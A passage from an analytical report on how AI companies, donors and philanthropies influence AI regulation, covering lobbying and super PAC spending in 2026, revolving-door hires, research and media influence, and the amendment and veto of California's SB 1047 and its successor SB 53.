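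A third way companies can shape the rules is to write the first draft. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, and leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Some of the experts worried that these documents would set the agenda for regulation. A legislator short of time may well start from a company's policy and argue about the details. The public could still gain if the policy is good, and Wei and colleagues say self-regulation can often be beneficial.

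Companies' expertise gives them less influence over the rules when they contradict each other. Altman told the Senate that he feared his industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Around the same time, according to one of the interviewed experts, others in the industry were saying that anyone who really understood AI would see there was nothing to fear. A policymaker who hears both has to look for a third opinion. But talk of danger can also set the agenda. Tran and colleagues cite research by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit the firms.

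### Selective release of information

Once policymakers choose a problem to address, they need facts about it, and companies can choose which facts to release. The experts complained that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, that developers kept the contents of their training data secret, and that some developers said they had no information about how their data suppliers treated workers. One expert expected companies to answer official inquiries slowly or incompletely. Companies also publish flattering examples of responsible use, partly to suggest that regulation is unnecessary.

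A developer can mislead policymakers without lying. Suppose it runs 20 tests to see whether its model will help with a cyberattack. The model refuses in 15 and helps in five, and the developer publishes only the 15 refusals. Every published result is accurate, but a policymaker who reads them sees a perfect record. This works only if the policymaker doesn't know how many tests the developer ran. One who knows there were 20 will probably assume that the model helped in the other five.

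Companies can have good reasons for secrecy, since a full account of how a model helped with a cyberattack might be useful to criminals. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, and employees leave and talk. Insiders testified at the last of the six Senate hearings, including Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. But outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the company's permission, and some of the most dangerous systems are likely to be unreleased.

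### Information overload

A company can also overwhelm officials with information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens when American agencies make rules. An agency must by law consider everything people submit, with no limit on the amount, whereas appeal courts limit the length of a brief and even the size of its type. Companies therefore have good reason to include every argument and technical detail they can think of, especially since they may want to rely on it later in a lawsuit.

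Suppose a consumer group has 200 hours to spend on a rule about AI testing and needs 150 of them to read the proposal and write a response. If companies then file documents that take 400 hours to read, the group can't answer them. The dispute may also have become so technical by then that the group can't explain to its donors why it matters. The group drops out, and the agency faces a well-funded, unopposed industry that may sue.

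Unlike bribery or the promise of a job, this can happen to honest officials who are trying to resist the industry. It can also happen by accident, because a company that is merely being thorough leaves everyone else with the same reading to do. The accidental version might not count as capture in the stricter sense, since Carpenter and Moss require the industry to have intended the result.

Only one of the experts raised overload as a concern for AI, pointing to the many industry comments on a risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. This is unsurprising, because overload depends on an agency that has to consider every filing and fears a lawsuit, whereas a senator can ignore a long letter. In early 2024 the United States was not yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI. Reading filings also takes much less work than it did in 2010. Tran and colleagues used one of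 Google's language models to extract the citations from 2,664 public comments, and an agency or a small charity could do something similar. But the same models make it just as easy to write a 500-page filing.

### Research and the media

Policymakers who distrust companies often turn to academics, and academic capture occurs when industry sways policy through those academics. Companies pay for laboratories and professorships, and they supply the computing power that academics need to study large models and that universities mostly can't afford. Birhane and colleagues also describe scholars who draw large salaries from technology companies while publishing under a university's name. Policymakers who consult these scholars may not know that they also work for a company.

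Industry funding can shift a debate without changing anybody's mind. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry can just support people who already agree with it. Suppose 100 researchers each write one paper a year, half of them for strict AI rules and half against. A company then gives grants to 20 of the opponents, which let them write two papers each. Nobody has written anything dishonest, but a policymaker who counts the papers will find 70 against strict rules and 50 for them. A foundation worried about AI could use grants to tilt the count the other way.

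The danger is greater when the company is the employer. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in 2020 in a dispute over a paper she co-wrote on the harms of large language models. Leach says Google ousted her, while Google said at the time that it had accepted her resignation. Either way, other employees could see that publishing such work was risky. The paper still came out, and the dispute made it far more famous.

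Sponsorship doesn't reliably prevent criticism either. Birhane and colleagues list two conferences, FAccT and AIES, among the research venues that big technology companies sponsor. They presented their attack on those companies at FAccT, and Wei and colleagues presented theirs at AIES. Industry money may have more effect on which questions researchers can afford to study. A university team can criticise a company's hiring or lobbying after doing some interviews, but to check whether a frontier model is deceiving its developers, it needs computing power and access that the company controls.

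Journalists have a similar problem, since much AI news consists of company announcements. Companies also supply executives to interview, and sometimes pay for sponsored articles or help host a newspaper's events. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles in which corporate figures were by far the most quoted, and nobody from civil society was among the top 25 people or organisations. Another analysis found that the New York Times quoted technology companies 67% of the time and civil society 6%.

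A reporter who covers a new model has to quote the company that made it, and quoting a company doesn't mean endorsing it. It is more telling that journalists described industry insiders as "experts" and people from civil society as "sceptics", because readers would naturally give the first group more weight. However, two of the experts interviewed for the study pointed out that news outlets can be strongly hostile to technology companies. Both had worked in Congress, so they are the closest in the study to the people favourable coverage is supposed to win over.

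### Status and shared background

Engstrom describes theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry gets regulators to think as it does. Regulators may adopt the industry's assumptions because they share a background with its people, know them, or admire their status. Status came up as a concern for AI in seven of the interviews.

According to the experts, executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside specialists as old and out of date, and claim that only the "builders" understand the technology. Some politicians also enjoy being seen with the head of a fashionable company. Policymakers then hear from a system's builder that it is safe, and this is persuasive even when the builder would lose billions if the system were unsafe. Building a system doesn't make someone an expert on how society should handle it, and some admired figures in AI may not understand the technical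 details either.

It is hard to tell whether policymakers are deferring too much to industry experts or just being sensible, because the experts often do know more. A former staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress both useful information and points that served the company, and only another expert could have separated the two. One rough check is to ask whether the policymaker would have believed the same claim, with the same evidence, from a graduate student.

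Shared background seems to matter less for AI so far. None of the experts suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry as scholars think financial regulators came to do with banks. Status can also favour regulation, since the head of an AI company who calls for strict rules is heard as respectfully as one who opposes them.

### What 100 news articles can show

Birhane and colleagues tried to cover all these channels and more with a list of 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim". They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection the researchers had shared with one another in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

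They also recorded the arguments that people in the articles made against regulation. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. Appeals to the national interest came third, and appeals to competitiveness fourth, at 12%. These arguments closely resemble those Leach heard in the Senate, which is decent evidence that they are widespread.

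The total of 249 instances is much less useful, and the researchers never offered it as a measure of how much capture occurs. The first set of articles was almost certain to contain capture mechanisms because the researchers had collected them for that reason. Lobbying appeared in 40% of that set but only 3% of the Reuters articles. The Reuters set is the better guide to how often the press reports these subjects. The innovation argument appeared in 13% of its articles and red tape in 11%.

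The categories were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles they had no mechanism in common. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped the cases they couldn't agree on. For example, one reader labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence startup as economic coercion of the German government, and the other didn't. They dropped that label after deciding that coercion needs an explicit threat. Discussion like this improves the labels, but another pair of readers might have reached a rather different total.

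Some of the mechanisms wouldn't count as capture even if everyone agreed on the label. Breaking existing laws was among the most common, but a company that ignores copyright law hasn't influenced a rule. And a minister who worries about competitiveness may not have got the idea from industry.

### What companies file in public

Tran and colleagues studied a narrower question that they could answer more precisely, using 2,664 substantial comments from 40 dockets on AI at ten US federal agencies. A docket is a public file that an agency usually opens when it proposes a rule or asks for information, and anyone can send comments to it. If companies were winning by supplying more evidence than anyone else, the citations in these comments should have shown it.

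For a comment of typical length, one model predicts about four citations from a business, seven from a trade association, and nine or ten from a university or civil society group. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and civil society groups at more than three times. Only private individuals cited less than businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so some firms may leave legal arguments to their associations.

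Businesses did not stand out for citing themselves either, though earlier research on public health had suggested they would. More than half of the 779 commenters cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of all self-citations. That group consisted of 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. The paper's figures don't fit the claim in its discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Among the cited works checked for self-citation, 40% of those from universities were self-citations, compared with 16% of those from businesses.

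These results count against the idea that companies flood AI dockets with studies, but they don't refute Wagner, whose argument is about volume. Comparing comments of equal length ignores the difference between a company that files 200 pages and a charity that files five. The researchers also left out reports attached to comments, and attachments are an obvious way to overload an agency. A company's most valuable information may not appear as a citation. A developer that says a proposed test would delay its next model by six months cites nothing, and the agency may have no way to check the claim.

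### Why the studies can all be right

By the time a public docket opens, an agency has usually decided what the problem is and which remedies to ask about, and it may have talked to companies for months. This timing may help explain why Tran and colleagues found that businesses provide fewer sources in the docket than almost any other group, even though Wei and colleagues heard that companies control the agenda and much of the information, and Birhane and colleagues found industry's arguments widespread in the news.

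Research on other industries suggests that these early conversations matter. *Ex Parte* (2014), a study of off-the-record contacts between interest groups and American agencies, found that these contacts sometimes influenced a rule before the agency proposed it, even after accounting for more public forms of participation. It also found signs that they helped get some rules withdrawn before the public saw them.

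*Rulemaking in the Shade*, by Wagner and two colleagues, studied federal limits on toxic air pollution for over 100 industries. Before the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a rule, it had an average of 84 informal communications with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. After the public commented, changes to the rules that favoured industry outnumbered those that favoured the public interest by four to one. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes, and the agency probably needed to ask factories about their equipment. But an average of 0.7 means that it proposed many of these rules without first hearing from any public interest group.

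AI might follow the same pattern. Suppose a developer privately persuades an agency to focus on how companies should report their safety tests, and the agency opens a docket on reporting. Universities and charities send in long, careful comments full of citations, while the developer sends two pages. A researcher who counted the citations would conclude that the developer had contributed least, although it had already achieved its aim of keeping government-run testing off the docket.

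This explanation is plausible, but none of these three studies counted private contacts over AI rules, so they can't confirm it. The comparison with air pollution is also imperfect. Industry supplied about 81% of the comments on the pollution rules and public interest groups 4%, while businesses were about a quarter of the commenters in the AI dockets. More people are watching AI than ever watched limits on factory emissions, which may make private agenda-setting harder. Companies may also have put little effort into the AI dockets because many of those dockets were requests for information that never led to a rule.

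## How lobbying, campaign money and job moves shape the rules

Private contacts between AI developers and officials are hard to count, but American law requires companies to report their spending on lobbying and political groups to report their spending on elections. Both figures have grown quickly, although it is much harder to tell what the spending achieved.

### What the spending buys

Companies that lobby are mainly paying for time with decision-makers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers of Congress and White House officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The topics included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

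Campaign donations make such meetings easier to get. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman described a randomised experiment with 191 congressional offices. A political group asked each office to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that the visitors were constituents. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected donors. Because the offices were chosen at random, donors' tendency to give to politicians who already like them can't explain the difference. The experiment did not test whether donations also affect votes.

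Access to officials helps companies most while a rule is still a draft. An executive order of June 2026 lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read a draft of the framework for these voluntary reviews and sent edits. These companies could probably spot an unworkable requirement faster than anyone else, and a White House official said the administration was engaging with many other companies too. But the government announced that the framework was finished and didn't publish it, so outsiders couldn't see what the companies had changed.

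Money can also work as a threat. A super PAC is a political group that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. If one spends $10 million to defeat a legislator who wrote an AI bill, other legislators learn that they could be targeted for doing the same. Twenty of them might drop similar bills. The group would have spent nothing in their districts, and no public record would show that it had influenced them.

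An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to annoy it, even if no one has offered a job. But the same hope can make an official stricter, since companies also pay well for people who wrote demanding rules and know how to comply with them.

### What the lobbying figures cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 article from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. This was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

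These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic alone takes in $65 billion a year, or about $7.4 million an hour. If spending on this scale reliably bought favourable laws, we would expect the companies to spend far more. The fact that they don't is a reason to doubt that money simply buys policy. Stephen Ansolabehere and two colleagues raised the same puzzle about American politics as a whole in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003).

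The older technology companies spend more, but not only on AI. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying, Amazon $4.4 million, Google $3.6 million and Microsoft $2 million. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that these companies also lobby on privacy, trade, digital taxes and copyright. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work alone in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. Any such estimate involves some guesswork, because each filing gives one total for all the subjects it lists.

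Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists employed by Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

Lobbying filings list the bills and agencies a lobbyist worked on but don't have to state what the company wanted, so the totals are easy to misread. An advocate quoted by POGO complains that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO also reports that some of the companies favour more oversight. Its total combines spending by Anthropic, which wants tighter limits on exports of advanced chips, and Nvidia, which has fought them.

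The federal filings also leave out lobbying of state governments, most advertising, grants to think tanks, and work by people who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying. POGO's growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* add up to $4.4 million for the same quarter. The rising trend is therefore more reliable than any single total.

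### The rival super PACs

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national AI law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network said it had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

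Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised over $80 million by June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic (2026) gave this arm $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on condition that none of it went towards electing candidates. The condition may limit campaign spending less than it seems to, because if Public First Action had already planned to spend $40 million on public education, it can use Anthropic's money for that and other donors' money for campaigns. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei also gave the network $1 million of his own money.

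The two networks disagree less than their fights suggest. According to an article posted by Representative Lieu's office, both support some guardrails and differ most over whether a federal standard should replace state laws. The article also says that Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors. Leading the Future has a disclosure problem too. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal rules.

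Meta set up its own groups. It pledged $65 million to four super PACs, then took back $25 million during the summer, according to a New York Times report described in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). Brockman reportedly cancelled a further $25 million for Leading the Future.

### The Bores race and the November results

The most expensive fight was in Manhattan, where Alex Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Some tallies of his support are higher, such as the $18 million in City & State (2026), which includes a super PAC funded by a crypto billionaire. Micah Lasher beat Bores 39% to 35%, according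 to the unofficial count in PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026).

Leading the Future spent $8 million, but this may not explain Bores's loss to Lasher, since Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Lasher also had help from Michael Bloomberg, who put $10 million into a super PAC for him, as Gothamist reports. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, adds that Lasher was the favourite and promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores, so the seat still went to a supporter of regulation.

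Adam Kovacevich, who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. If so, Leading the Future may have cared less about the seat than about warning anyone planning a bill like the RAISE Act. Not every politician was deterred. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop his AI transparency bill, won a state Senate race after attacking AI super PAC money, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

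The AI groups became cautious after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table uses Sataua's figures to show five cases in which they did spend on competitive races.

| Race | Candidate | Backer | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group | $4.8 million | Lost |
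| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $274,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |

The three biggest bets lost and the two smallest won. The money probably didn't cause many of these losses, although Graham's opponent used the money against her by nicknaming her "Data Center Darline". All three losers were Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress and voters were angry about data centres (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

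### Why wins are weak evidence

A super PAC can have a high win rate without changing the result of any race. If it backs 80 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and 20 who each have a 50% chance, it should expect about 88 wins even if its spending has no effect.

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, advertised a success rate of about 92% in 2026. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the AI and crypto groups together had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election.

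The money may still have bought influence. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Spending there is unlikely to change who wins, but it is a sensible way to befriend people who will certainly be in Congress, and the Kalla and Broockman experiment suggests that they will be easier to meet afterwards.

The advertisements support this reading because many of them had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm called one in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that a television advertisement for the Texas candidate never explicitly mentioned AI. He knows who paid for it, although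 voters who liked it were not telling him what to do about AI policy.

Later votes in Congress wouldn't show whether the money changed anyone's position either. A senator who opposes AI regulation and receives $500,000 from Leading the Future may have opposed it for years, and the donation may be a reward or a way to keep an ally in office.

### Job moves and financial stakes

David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, had his own financial interests in AI while he advised the president on it. Sacks and his investment firm sold some holdings but kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). The White House gave him ethics waivers, which Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, called a sham. Sacks said he had sold his AI and crypto investments before taking the job, according to SFist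 (2025). The two accounts conflict unless Sacks defines AI companies more narrowly than the reporters do, which is possible because so many software firms now use AI.

This doesn't prove that Sacks's investments shaped his advice. Many people who own no AI shares also think state AI laws are a mistake. But the public can't easily tell whether an official with these investments is giving an honest opinion, and the waivers removed the usual protection against that doubt. Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI policy by June 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), though he still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers.

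Officials also leave government for AI companies. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, joined OpenAI in July 2026 to help lead a unit that works on frontier AI policy, including legislative proposals (Awesome Capital, *OpenAI Taps Trump's Former AI Adviser For New Strategy Role*, 2026). OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll as a national security adviser two months after he resigned as Army Secretary. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an academic who thinks the hire could raise conflict-of-interest concerns.

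Anthropic has recruited from both parties. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined its board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). The Daily Beast lists its hires from the Biden administration, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up to test frontier models. Her move comes closest to the classic case of an official joining a company she oversaw, but the institute could not punish companies, which limits what a friendly director could have done for them.

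The advocacy group Revolving Door Project has identified more than 100 former senior Biden officials who went to the AI industry, 22 of them to OpenAI. The group counts large companies such as Amazon as part of the industry, though these companies hire former officials for many reasons. The count also can't show whether any of these people changed a decision while in government.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office. Their knowledge of policy hadn't changed, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. But the lobbyists kept most of their revenue, which suggests that their expertise or other contacts were worth more. Connections can also be a handicap. Anthropic's Biden-era hires annoyed Trump officials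 who worked on AI, according to Varnham O'Regan in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*.

European politicians have made similar moves. Rishi Sunak, who as British prime minister hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025 and said he would give his pay to charity. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, joined OpenAI to run its partnerships with governments. He had left office in 2016, long before ChatGPT, so he is very unlikely to have made any decision with that job in mind. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French AI company Mistral, and then argued publicly against strict European rules for models like Mistral's.

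People also move from industry into government. Jade Leung, for example, left OpenAI and became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Banning such hires could reduce conflicts of interest but increase information capture, because a testing body with nobody from a frontier lab would find it harder to notice when a company had made a test too easy.

### Philanthropy by the same standard

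People who fear an AI catastrophe also pay to influence policy. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for AI policy research at think tanks and for fellowships that place AI specialists in government. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that fellows from one of its grantees, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, were working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. A busy senator will probably rely on a knowledgeable assistant whom someone else pays for, much as other senators rely on lobbyists.

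In an earlier case, Jason Matheny, the founding director of a Georgetown University research centre, brought Ben Buchanan from the same centre into the Biden White House to help write the administration's AI policies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that both had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and that some people consider this a conflict of interest. Buchanan later became an adviser to Anthropic.

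Critics of this network think it has drawn officials' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination. They also point out that strict rules might help Anthropic, which Moskovitz backed early. Defenders reply that governments badly need technical expertise, and that the law Matheny used exists to bring in specialists from universities and think tanks. They also argue that a foundation, unlike a company, doesn't expect to earn back the money it gives. Horizon says it doesn't tell its fellows what to think.

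The last argument is a good one about motive, but it doesn't show that the influence is harmless. A donor who sincerely overestimates a danger can push a government into a bad rule as effectively as a greedy company, and may try harder. If critics of OpenAI have to show that its lobbying changed a rule and left the public worse off, critics of Open Philanthropy should have to show the same about its grants. The fellowships and the Georgetown connections are evidence of organised influence, but they don't show that it made policy worse.

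### How much lobbying changes policy

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. It counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms.

The research is less clear about how much money shapes policy. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed a random sample of 98 Washington lobbying issues for four years and interviewed advocates on the different sides. Policy didn't change on most of the issues. The side with more money had only a slight advantage, partly because rich organisations often opposed one another, as Anthropic and Nvidia do over chip exports, or had poorer groups as allies.

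The study doesn't show that money is useless. Existing policy already reflects earlier victories, so a wealthy industry may spend heavily just to keep what it has, and nothing visible happens when it succeeds. The sample also covered only issues that people were openly fighting over, so it left out ideas that nobody dared to bring to Congress.

Existing policy is hard to change, which helps companies that want no binding federal AI rules, because they only have to stop bills. But it works against Leading the Future's main goal, a national law that overrides state AI rules. That law has to get through the same slow Congress, and until it does, states can keep writing their own rules.

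## How frontier AI bills changed on the way to law in the United States

California, New York and Illinois now have safety laws for frontier AI. Comparing successive versions of a bill shows which duties legislators removed and when. It is harder to find out who asked for each change, and whether there was another reason for it, such as constitutional limits, cost or better drafting. Lobbying totals can't show whether companies shaped these laws.

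### SB 1047 and Anthropic's requests

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed an early version, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and models likely to match their performance. Before training one, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. It would have had to certify its answer, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that couldn't rule out these capabilities would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. It also couldn't have trained or released the model if the risk remained unreasonable.

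In July, Anthropic (2024) sent legislators a detailed list of changes it wanted in return for supporting SB 1047. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups sponsoring the bill, described the August amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the amended text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces.

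| Anthropic's request | Amended bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, but an existing agency took over its main powers |
| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Partly granted: fines required harm or an imminent threat, but courts could still order a company to comply |
| Count the quality of a company's safety plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Granted |
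| Remove the penalty of perjury | Granted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Granted |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents, up from 72 hours | Refused |
| Remove identity checks on large buyers of computing power | Refused |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | Mostly refused |

In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. The company thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs.

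Some of these changes simply improved the drafting. The pricing rules had little to do with catastrophes, and the amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a standard courts already use in negligence cases. Legislators also made parts of the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish their safety plans and adding fines for auditors who knowingly lied.

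The limits on enforcement are more debatable. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might force companies to adopt useless ones. It preferred to let companies choose their own precautions and to hold them liable if a bad safety plan contributed to a catastrophe.

But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion in damage, its victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Anthropic would still have let the state act against imminent catastrophic risks, which reduces the problem if officials notice the danger in time.

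The amended bill was still strict. It banned the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly independent audits from 2026. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations.

### The veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and the startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned in a letter that it could "kill California tech", as LAist reported. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead.

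A company's letters don't always show its full position on a bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that seven large AI companies, including Anthropic, either lobbied against SB 1047 or belonged to trade groups that did. The article acknowledges that members don't necessarily agree with everything their trade group does, which makes it harder to tell what each company wanted.

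Some of the opposition came from outside the industry. Members of Congress wrote in a letter posted by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that the bill still had "substantial problems" after the August amendments.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom 2024), he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

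A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers that pass the same computing threshold and also have revenue above $500 million. This was an odd law to sign if he had mainly worried about missing small but dangerous models. It fits his second objection much better because it sets hardly any standards for what a model may do.

Newsom also wrote that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor might protect such an industry for its jobs and taxes without being lobbied, and that alone would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. But San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that 165 opponents on the industry's side put intense pressure on Sacramento before the veto.

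Newsom then set up a group of researchers, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to propose better rules. Li had campaigned against SB 1047, and her AI startup had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Despite this apparent risk of capture, the group's June 2025 report recommended most of what Newsom had vetoed, according to San Francisco Public Press.

### What survived in SB 53

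Wiener based SB 53 partly on that report. The law has been in force since January 2026, and the table compares it with the amended SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
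| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of computing power, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The fines aren't perfectly comparable because SB 1047 allowed them only for harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 allows them for failing to publish a document. Still, $1 million is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size.

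Losing the release ban and the shutdown requirement probably matters most for existential risk, because they bear most directly on an AI system that escapes its developer's control. A published plan helps only if the plan is good or if embarrassment makes the company improve it.

SB 53 contained much of the relief that Anthropic had requested in 2024, including 15 days to report incidents, no identity checks on buyers of computing power, and no whistleblower protection for contractors. But Anthropic had also proposed that developers share liability for catastrophes, in place of the stricter rules, and had called this the core of its plan. SB 53 left that liability out, and Wiener announced the change with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

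Anthropic supported SB 53 anyway. According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), the company wrote that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did, and would remove the competitive incentive to do less. The second point is a reasonable defence of a law that adds little that is new.

### The amendments of September 2025

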